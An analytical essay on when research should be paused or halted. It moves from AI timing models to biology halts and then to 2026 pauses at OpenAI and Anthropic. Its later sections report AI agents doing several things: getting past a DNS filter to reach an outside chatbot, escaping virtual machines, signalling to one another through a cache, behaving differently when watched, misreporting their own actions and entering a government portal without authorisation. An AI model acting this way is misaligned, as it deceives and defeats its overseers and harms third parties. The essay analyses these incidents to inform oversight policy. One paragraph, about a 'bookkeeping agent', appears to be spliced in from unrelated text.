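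Jones leaves out safety research and the possibility that a delay could make AI safer. The model also treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. Houlden (2024) summarized and extended Jones's paper in a post, adding pauses to the model. According to an August 2025 correction to the post, the code had contained an error, and fixing it made some pause optimal in certain cases.

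### How long to wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts even more weight on longer lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might live another 1,400. Launching it immediately therefore raises their life expectancy if

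(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

Bostrom compares this to a patient with heart disease who is considering risky surgery and may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) addresses a similar question about timing. In that model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the proportional gain in safety exceeds the background risk. Bostrom includes ordinary deaths in that risk. For most combinations of starting risk and safety progress, the best delay is no more than a few years. It is longest when progress is fairly slow, because fast progress soon makes waiting unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless.

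Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the actual system to test. So the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This assumes that the system does no harm during testing. For research that meets the fourth condition for stopping, a pause before deployment comes too late.

The model also overstates the harm of a short delay because it assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the world's population. Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk of failure and a year of safety work would cut it to 18%. The chance of success would then rise from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%. At the model's death rate, this gain would roughly offset the deaths during that year, but at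 the actual rate waiting is clearly worthwhile.

Leaving out future generations matters more. Bostrom planned to analyse their interests too but set this aside. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. A critic on the forum LessWrong predicted that people would use the paper's calculations to make acceleration seem desirable. Bostrom replied that the paper examines one component of a more complicated ethical view and doesn't give an overall verdict.

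Bostrom discusses how a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, which would reduce s in the break-even formula, possibly below zero. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance explosively afterwards. A temporary pause might also become permanent, making B much larger than the pause's supporters had expected.

The value of a delay depends mostly on how much safety it buys, and Gan examines what happens if nobody knows how much that is. Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. A regulator wants to cap the industry's monthly risk at about 5%, and can delay development by at most a year before a rival catches up.

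Without any safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the cap, so researchers have to halve the risk almost six times. If they put all their computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is 17.2 months, within the 30 months the regulator's schedule allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline.

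One plan that can meet both is to spend a year on safety research alone and then develop AI at the original speed. If safety research is 69% as productive as assumed, this plan reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of their value in the first two years. These figures illustrate the AI Futures Project's judgements and aren't estimates. Gan also assumes that the companies obey and that the danger ends once AI reaches the final level, and the model doesn't include the rival's behaviour. The 8% risk is four times the residual risk in the example at the start, where a complete stop was already the better choice.

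### Disagreement about the numbers

People can agree on every step of the break-even formula and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about p. Gan cites estimates of 75% from the AI Futures Project, 25% from a forecasting group for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. These figures cover somewhat different events and periods. If m, L and B keep their earlier values and s is 1, stopping is better whenever p is above 7.5%. The first two estimates are well above that threshold, but the survey medians fall on both sides of it. Past catastrophes can't settle the disagreement, because nobody has yet lost control of a superintelligent system.

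Errors in L can matter just as much. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. If people underestimated L by the same factor of 2.5 in the example where s is 0.5, stopping would save 25 instead of 10 and become the better choice.

Much of the disagreement about L is about values, so more research won't resolve it. Anyone who counts all future generations will put L far higher than Bostrom does. But a higher L doesn't always favour stopping. In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but raises it to over 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because future people would live longer too.

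Averaging experts' estimates of p and m separately can also mislead. Suppose half the experts put p at 2% and think mitigation removes 90% of the risk, while the other half put p at 50% and think mitigation removes only 20%. Averaging p and m separately gives a residual risk of about 12%, but calculating each group's residual risk and then averaging gives about 20%. The second method is correct because it accounts for the fact that the experts who expect the most danger also trust mitigation least.

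People can often agree more easily on whether p is above a threshold than on its exact value. Stopping is better when p is above B divided by s × (1 − m) × L, so the threshold falls when stopping sacrifices less. If B were 1 instead of 15, the threshold would be 0.5%, and every estimate Gan cites is at least ten times that.

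## Research that other sciences have halted or allowed under safeguards

Biologists have several times had to choose between safeguards and a halt without a reliable value for p. In 1974, eleven molecular biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, and conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". That halt lasted about seven months and ended in safety rules. Since 2012, researchers who make influenza viruses more transmissible have stopped and restarted twice, and the US government has now stopped paying for such work. Many biologists also oppose ever building mirror organisms, which do not exist yet.

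### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. To make copies of this recombinant DNA, they put it into the bacterium *E. coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) feared that the new DNA might therefore spread among people, animals and plants. For example, a gene for antibiotic resistance could end up in a dangerous bacterium, or bacteria carrying DNA from a tumour virus could make cancer more common.

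Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, chaired the committee that wrote the letter for the US National Academy of Sciences. Several members, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped to develop the technique, so they were asking for limits on their own work. They wanted scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that those bacteria did not already carry
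- joining DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

They asked colleagues only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. The halt would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the DNA spreading, and an international meeting early the next year would review both questions. Compared with the 2023 letter on AI, the letter was much more precise about what should stop and how people would decide whether to resume.

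About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that they agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research behind two kinds of barrier. Physical barriers ranged from lab coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory to air locks, compulsory showers and filters on the exhaust air. Biological barriers were bacteria and DNA carriers that could barely survive outside the laboratory. The participants expected the biological barriers to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude".

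The guiding rule was to match containment to the estimated risk. DNA from mammals and birds, for example, needed stronger containment than DNA from frogs or insects, because it was more likely to carry viruses that could infect people. The rules would be strictest at the start and change as people learned more. Scientists were still not to clone DNA from highly dangerous microbes or DNA containing toxin genes, or to grow more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products, because no available containment was good enough.

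The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed, despite protests from many scientists. Complying was fairly easy, though, because a biologist who waited lost only a few months, knew roughly when the meeting would be, and didn't fall behind rivals who were also waiting. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the principles into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience made the original fears look exaggerated.

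### Transmissible influenza

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely passed from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. An altered virus might start a pandemic if it escaped, and someone might use the published methods to make a weapon. The researchers thought the work would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines.

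In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced a 60-day pause in making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and in experimenting with the transmissible viruses they already had. They extended the pause to about a year and appear to have kept to it. When they ended it in January 2013, they said governments had had time to review the work. But they asked researchers in countries that had not yet settled their safety rules, including the United States, to keep waiting.

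The available safeguards were mostly physical: sealed laboratories, filtered air, breathing equipment and staff vaccination. Disabled organisms, like those recommended at Asilomar, were less useful for flu research. Researchers can learn something from single viral proteins or weakened strains, but they can't learn everything that makes flu spread from a virus that can't spread.

The US government imposed a second pause in October 2014, after several accidents at its own laboratories. Staff at one may have been exposed to live anthrax, a shipment of a mild flu virus turned out to contain H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. The government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected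 21 projects, ten of which NIH later exempted. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and a government panel began reviewing such projects before they received funding. The panel considered, among other things, whether a safer experiment could answer the same scientific question. It later approved new work by Kawaoka and Fouchier.

The government reversed course again in May 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bars federal agencies from funding work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could have serious consequences for society. These outcomes include making a biological agent more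 transmissible and bringing back an extinct one. If a project might produce such an outcome but probably won't, an independent body must review it first. Researchers who produce one by accident must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Designing such agents purely on a computer is still allowed in most cases.

Many microbiologists dislike the policy. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that it defines the prohibited categories broadly and that shutting down such research would impede the response to outbreaks. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter rules fear that the vague wording will complicate decisions about what the government will support. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, rejects the objection and points out that most of the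 seven categories already appeared in a 2004 report on research that could be misused. He welcomes the end of federal funding for experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. However, the categories' age doesn't make them clear, and the difficult cases are experiments whose danger is hard to predict. A researcher who guesses wrong can lose federal funding for up to five years.

It is too early to tell whether this halt will last. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance, and the 2025 suspension stays in place until they issue it and set up the reviews. The policy also applies only to institutions that take federal money. As Jones Day (2026) noted in November, stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation, so a company could still fund it privately.

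### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. On its own, it would work like any other bacterium. But antibodies and the viruses that infect bacteria have shapes that fit ordinary molecules, so they would fit a mirror bacterium poorly.

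In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, so a mirror version would probably find food. Experiments have also shown that mirror proteins don't reliably provoke antibodies.

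Two of the 38 recall in Think Global Health that most of the group were sceptical of the danger at first, and that some had been working towards the technology themselves. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a team that wanted to design, build and deploy mirror cells.

Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody create mirror organisms, and that funders refuse to pay for research with that goal. They would also stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, both of which are steps toward a mirror organism. They would not restrict most research on building cells from scratch, or ordinary research on mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

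Scientists assessing the risks of mirror bacteria considered the safeguards used for recombinant DNA and found them inadequate. Researchers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but it might evolve to survive without the nutrient, or somebody might make a mistake. Accidents also happen in the most secure laboratories. Even a bacterium that never escaped would be dangerous, because other people could fairly easily remove its safeguards or build a version without them.

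Countermeasures against mirror life would be too late and too limited. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), WHO expects that most existing antibiotics would fail. New drugs and vaccines might protect some people, but protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that containment and defence could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

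The benefits are small by comparison. Mirror bacteria might be useful for making mirror molecules, but chemists can already make them by other means.

The ban Adamala and colleagues propose would end if compelling evidence showed that mirror life wasn't extraordinarily dangerous, so it is strictly speaking a pause. Researchers could already gather some of that evidence. Ireland reports that computer simulations support the prediction about antibiotics, but the prediction about immune systems is less certain. Certain sugars that help immune systems distinguish the body's own cells from foreign ones occur in different mirror forms across species, so immune systems may recognize mirror organisms more readily than predicted. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, wants laboratories to test this with mirror molecules, which wouldn't bring anyone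 closer to building a mirror organism.

In late 2026 the halt was still informal. Several US funders had said they would not support attempts to create mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a global moratorium, but Ireland found in February that no major scientific body had put one in place. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. In July a footnote in the new US policy added mirror organisms to the research that federal agencies may not fund.

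Nobody appears to be trying to build a mirror cell, according to Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. But this is weak evidence that the halt on research works, since experts think success is still 10 to 30 years away. The halt will face a harder test if building one ever takes only a few months.

### Containment or the size of the harm

| | Recombinant DNA | Transmissible influenza | Mirror life |
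|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | New genes spreading through bacteria | A pandemic | Lethal infections across many species |
| Who called the halt | Scientists in the field | Scientists in 2012, the US government in 2014 and 2025 | Scientists, some of whom had worked towards it |
| What stopped | Two types of experiment | Making certain viruses more dangerous | Attempts to create mirror organisms |
| Containment | Laboratory barriers and disabled bacteria | Mainly laboratory barriers | Safeguards that could fail or that others could remove |
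| Result | Most work resumed in 1975 | Two pauses ended, and federal funding has stopped again | No global ban, but no known attempts |
| Did it hold? | Yes, for seven months | Apparently in 2012; later halts covered mainly US funding | Untested |

The size of the feared harm seems to explain these results quite well. People feared the least harm from recombinant DNA and allowed most of the research, while they fear the most from mirror life and want to prevent it entirely. But containment also gets worse in that order, so the comparison can't show whether the size of the harm or the quality of containment matters more. Changes within a single case are more informative.

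The halt of 1974 could end with either a better understanding of the hazards or better methods of preventing spread. Scientists had made little progress on the hazards by the time they met at Asilomar. Berg and colleagues wrote that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outdoors, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying the new DNA could infect higher organisms. But the participants had a plan for disabled bacteria, and this improvement in containment was enough for most of the work to resume.

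The exceptions fit this explanation too. The participants ruled out the most dangerous experiments only "at this time", with the containment they then had.

Influenza policy is harder to explain, because it kept changing while the danger of a flu pandemic was much the same in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2025. Concern about containment explains the pause of 2014, because the accidents had shown that laboratories were less secure than people thought. It doesn't explain why the pause ended three years later, when the main change was a new review procedure, or why funding stopped again in 2025. By then Covid-19 had killed millions of people, there was a dispute over whether the virus came from a laboratory, and the people in charge saw less benefit in the research. In an article that Wain-Hobson quotes, Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, called it shocking that scientific leaders had promoted these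 experiments as a way to reduce the risk of pandemics.

Containment therefore better explains how recombinant DNA research was handled, and it partly explains the handling of influenza research. Three famous cases can't establish a general rule, especially since the biologists in the later cases knew about Asilomar.

How much containment is enough still depends on the size of the harm. Suppose a laboratory has one escape every 1,000 years. If an escape kills ten people, the expected loss is one death per century. If it kills ten million, the expected loss is a million deaths per century, and containment would have to be a million times better to bring that down to one. Using disabled bacteria might improve it that much, but adding another set of air filters won't.

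Perrow put DNA research among the technologies to restrict rather than abandon, and he was right about most of it. But DNA research also includes work on mirror life, which meets all four conditions for stopping if the analysis in *Science* is roughly correct. The harm could be irreversible on an enormous scale, people couldn't respond in time, the danger comes from the aim itself, and an accident could happen before anyone decided to use the organism outside a laboratory.

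### Whether the lessons apply to AI

In AI research, a sandbox serves the purpose of laboratory walls, and the equivalent of a disabled bacterium would be a model that could do little harm even if it escaped. Such models exist, but frontier developers are trying to build more capable ones, and the abilities that make a model useful also make an escape dangerous. The flu researchers had the same problem, because they could not fully disable their viruses without losing what they wanted to study. AI is also harder to contain than bacteria because it can look for weaknesses in the containment procedures. OpenAI's agents did something like this in July 2026 and shared what they found.

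Critics of the comparison point to the money involved. In 1975 recombinant DNA had no practical application, so nobody had to give up a product. AI companies sell their models, compete for investors and would lose a great deal if they stopped while others continued. The biologists at Asilomar expected their technique to become very useful and waited anyway, but only for a few months, and most of their other work carried on. A halt to AI research could similarly cover only autonomous recursive self-improvement, so that companies could keep selling and improving their existing products. That would considerably reduce their losses, though perhaps not enough, because a company may see faster research as its best chance of beating its rivals.

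The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compares mirror life with nuclear weapons. Countries already had nuclear weapons when experts raised the alarm, and gained a strategic advantage from them, whereas mirror bacteria don't exist and seem to offer few benefits. AI is closer to nuclear weapons on both points, because governments and companies already use it and each expects an advantage from having the best systems. This is the main reason to doubt that a warning from scientists would be enough to stop dangerous AI research, even if it has been enough so far for mirror life.

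However, Kalra and colleagues think that someone might still pursue mirror life because they reject the warnings, believe they can control the risk, or want a weapon. They advise the United States to commit clearly to not developing it, even if it suspects that others are doing so, and to seek cooperation with China early. This advice only partly applies to AI, because a country that renounces advanced AI may give up a lot if others don't follow, while one that renounces mirror life gives up almost nothing.

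The number of people involved also differs, and for AI it depends on which research is halted. Thirty-nine flu researchers could arrange a pause by signing a letter because a few laboratories did most of the work. A halt to the largest AI training runs might involve even fewer organisations, since only a small number of companies have enough computing power to train a frontier model. A halt to research on algorithms would involve thousands of people with ordinary computers. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* warns that agreed stopping points work for legitimate researchers but may not deter someone who wants to cause a catastrophe.

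Funding gives governments less control over AI than over biology. NIH could halt flu experiments in 2014 by withholding grants, but the leading AI companies pay for their own research. Governments would need laws to stop that research, as they would for privately funded gain-of-function work. They would also need inspectors, because AI companies keep much of their research secret, whereas biologists usually publish their results and depend on colleagues who might notice a forbidden experiment.

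The remaining objection is that nobody can define which AI experiments to forbid. The 1974 letter named particular kinds of DNA, so a biologist could tell whether a planned experiment broke the rules. An AI company that lets a model write some of its code, then most of it, then choose which experiments to run, may never reach a step that is clearly different from the one before. A rule against "recursive self-improvement" would either ban much ordinary programming or leave each company to decide what counts.

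Biologists have a milder form of the same problem. They agree on what a mirror organism is, but not on how close anyone should get to making one. A mirror ribosome, for example, would make useful mirror proteins much easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Fady would prefer that nobody build one, but could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell. He thinks scientists should at least stop work that aims directly at mirror life while they argue about the rest.

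AI developers could start in the same way, by ruling out projects whose stated aim is to let AI systems design and train their successors without human approval. A company could evade a rule about aims by describing its project differently, so developers would also need a rule about results. The US policy on gain-of-function research has both, since it also covers dangerous results that researchers did not intend. An AI version might require a company to stop and report if a system started training a more capable one without approval, or if the pace of research passed an agreed limit. These limits would be somewhat arbitrary, but so was the 10-litre limit at Asilomar, and laboratories could tell whether they had exceeded it.

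## Pauses, cancelled releases and continued work at AI companies

In 2026 two AI companies stopped or delayed some of their work, though no law required it. OpenAI interrupted its training and cancelled a release, and Anthropic put off training its next model. These decisions fall at different points between fixing a problem and ending the work.

### OpenAI's first pauses

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a short pause in access to a model built to work on one task for a long time. Some staff had been using the model, and it failed in new ways that the company's usual tests had missed. Its persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. After pausing access, OpenAI used the failures to design new tests and improve the model's alignment.

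The breach of Hugging Face that month led to a larger pause. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then resumed them one by one. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. The reasons for the two-week pause were the breach and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

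OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while staff did smaller runs to look for signs of misalignment. Much other work on Astra also had to wait for more secure computers, which went to safety research first. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. Anthropic held at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

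OpenAI released Astra within weeks, and the pause probably hadn't settled whether the model was safe. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the testing in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Astra recognised that it was being tested about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether it was safe. A pause is much less useful if the tests at the end of it can't distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well because it is being tested.

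### The escape of 20 September

The next pause followed a smaller incident but covered more work. During training, an OpenAI agent had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues, without using the live internet. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, a filter blocked the direct request, but the agent got around it using DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers for computers. The agent tested the chatbot with a simple question about France, then sent 18 requests for help with its task.

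The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* that monitoring software detected the escape about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began to examine the alert three minutes later. Stopping the run still took about two and a half hours.

Nearly all the delay came after a person had started looking. OpenAI's 30-minute rule was already in force, but it applies only to the most severe alerts, and the company found that its monitors had rated the severity of some escapes of this kind too low. Staff had also sometimes assumed that an agent hadn't escaped if it didn't get its answer.

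After stopping the affected run, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It set no end date but made resuming conditional on confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). OpenAI thereby answered all four questions that a call to stop should answer, which the 2023 letter did not do. The weak point is that OpenAI alone judged whether it had met the conditions.

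The halt lasted eleven days. Before work resumed on 1 October, OpenAI put in two independent blocks, either of which should be enough to prevent the same escape. It limited DNS requests to a short list of domains and record types, and began adding software to spot unusual DNS activity. It also decided to start a fresh training run rather than return the model involved to training.

Training resumed without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages for agents to practise on. The red-teaming had given OpenAI good reason for this, because its test agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited internet connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The agents had also escaped from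 virtual machines, the simulated computers meant to confine them, and found a way to signal to one another through a processor's memory cache. OpenAI fixed the virtual machines it could and added checks for agents that try to collaborate.

Another control, OpenAI's Control Room, came more than a month after the restart. Anjaly Raj explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) that it can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and that it blocks every job if it fails. This is a real improvement, since OpenAI took more than a week in July to find and stop every copy of a model. But it would have done little on 20 September, because the 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitoring system gives the order.

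### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have replaced a model less than a month old. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor, because it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse at staying within its instructions, going ahead without permission and sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

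The bookkeeping agent had the same flaw, but this system is much more capable. It is also dishonest, which matters a lot because Mara's plan depends on logs and on a customer who knows what the agent is about to do.

OpenAI kept the base model, the version before reinforcement learning, and hoped to train later GPT-6 models from it. Reusing the base model makes sense if the fault came from the subsequent training, but the company would have to check whether it did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. The September pause did not cover the cancelled model.

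OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did visibly badly in tests. A few weeks earlier, the company had released its predecessor, Astra, even though testers couldn't reach a conclusion about it. A developer that treats an unclear result as a pass will tend to catch clumsy misbehaviour but miss misbehaviour that is better hidden.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. *Same Song, New Ticker*, published in the newsletter Tech Trenches in June, said that Anthropic's later pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, and dismissed it as a promise the company would never have to keep.

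On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down without waiting for others to do so. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he said that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Amodei said the delay was meant to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve alignment. He also said, in remarks carried by WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, that no particular incident had prompted the decision. If the improvements aren't good enough by January, the delay will continue.

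Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes what Anthropic is doing while it delays pretraining its next AI model by six weeks or more. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than a hundred others. Its most sensitive models must now run on computers that few people can access. Staff are also reviewing the training data and the tasks used in reinforcement learning, while smaller research projects continue.

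The second measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, the company may use the model for safety and security research if it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Amodei calls this a first step towards a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement. Without the wait, a new model could start work on its successor before people had studied how it behaves.

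Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect is probably this small partly because research continues during the delay, and staff can apply what they learn from smaller experiments to the larger run when it starts.

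The waiting period may have a larger effect. Using the same group's model of AI progress, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by 126. These delays are only two or three times the length of a single wait because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has argued for slowing down enough to gain an extra year or two. The estimates come from one forecasting model and could be far off, but the 126-day figure would have to be too low by a factor of about three for the 60-day wait to delay superintelligence by even one year.

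Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the run begin. Anthropic had already told investors in October, before its shares went on sale, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches says the company probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic's products kept coming out on schedule. The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety and which as capabilities, and some work, such as a better method for finding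 errors in training code, would help both.

### Whether any line of research ended

| Decision | What prompted it | What stopped | What went on | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | New kinds of failure in a long-running model | Staff access | New tests and alignment work | Repair, with a short pause |
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Smaller runs, with safety work first in line | Pause |
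| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | An agent reached an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Products and work on other models | Pause |
| OpenAI, late September | Deception and unauthorised actions by GPT-6.1 Astra | One release | Training from the same base model | Cancelled product, continued research |
| Anthropic, November | No single incident | The next pretraining run, for at least six weeks | Smaller research projects and existing products | Pause |
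| Anthropic, November | Fear of runaway self-improvement | Capabilities research with each new frontier model, for 14 days | The same research with older models | Repeated short pause |

None of these decisions ended a line of research. OpenAI gave up one product and one model in training, but it still aims to build agents that act on their own for long periods. Its decision to stop live internet access during frontier training came closest to a discontinuation, but it counts as a pause here because OpenAI will restore access once its safeguards justify it. OpenAI hasn't said what safeguards would be good enough.

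Under the criteria for stopping, the failures seen so far mostly don't warrant more than this. People noticed the September escape, it did little damage, and better barriers could plausibly prevent a repeat. However, OpenAI has not always noticed failures quickly. On 18 June one of its agents got into an Australian government medical portal without authorisation. OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August, nearly eight weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

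By the same criteria, however, autonomous recursive self-improvement should halt until researchers can detect and control a dangerous acceleration. Anthropic's 14-day wait is the only measure in the table aimed directly at self-improvement, but the rule as announced doesn't require a longer wait if researchers still don't understand the new model on day 14. Amodei's proposed law is better in this respect because a government agency could extend the wait.

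### What triggers a halt and who decides

Companies set out in advance when they would hold back a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 text, has two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model still in development reaches Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Critical is therefore the threshold that can stop research, if the safeguards aren't ready. OpenAI applied it to Astra on 7 August, when it determined that the model might have critical hacking ability. It added monitoring and kept much of the work on hold until it could meet the new security requirements.

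According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's residual risk and recommends whether it is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements such as those of the EU's AI Act, and may define catastrophic risk differently.

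The September pause had another kind of trigger. OpenAI now writes safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. The safety case for this training run relied on two assumptions, that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would catch any attempt that succeeded. Both turned out to be at least partly wrong, so OpenAI stopped the run. Stopping when an assumption fails is a good general rule, because a broken assumption is easier to recognise than a level of danger. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

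Under OpenAI's plan for safety cases, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist give the approvals. thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff, so that the power to veto isn't concentrated at one level of management. thezvi also wants an attempted escape to count as an incident even when a barrier stops it. That would have helped in September, when an agent failed to get an answer and staff took this to mean that nothing had happened.

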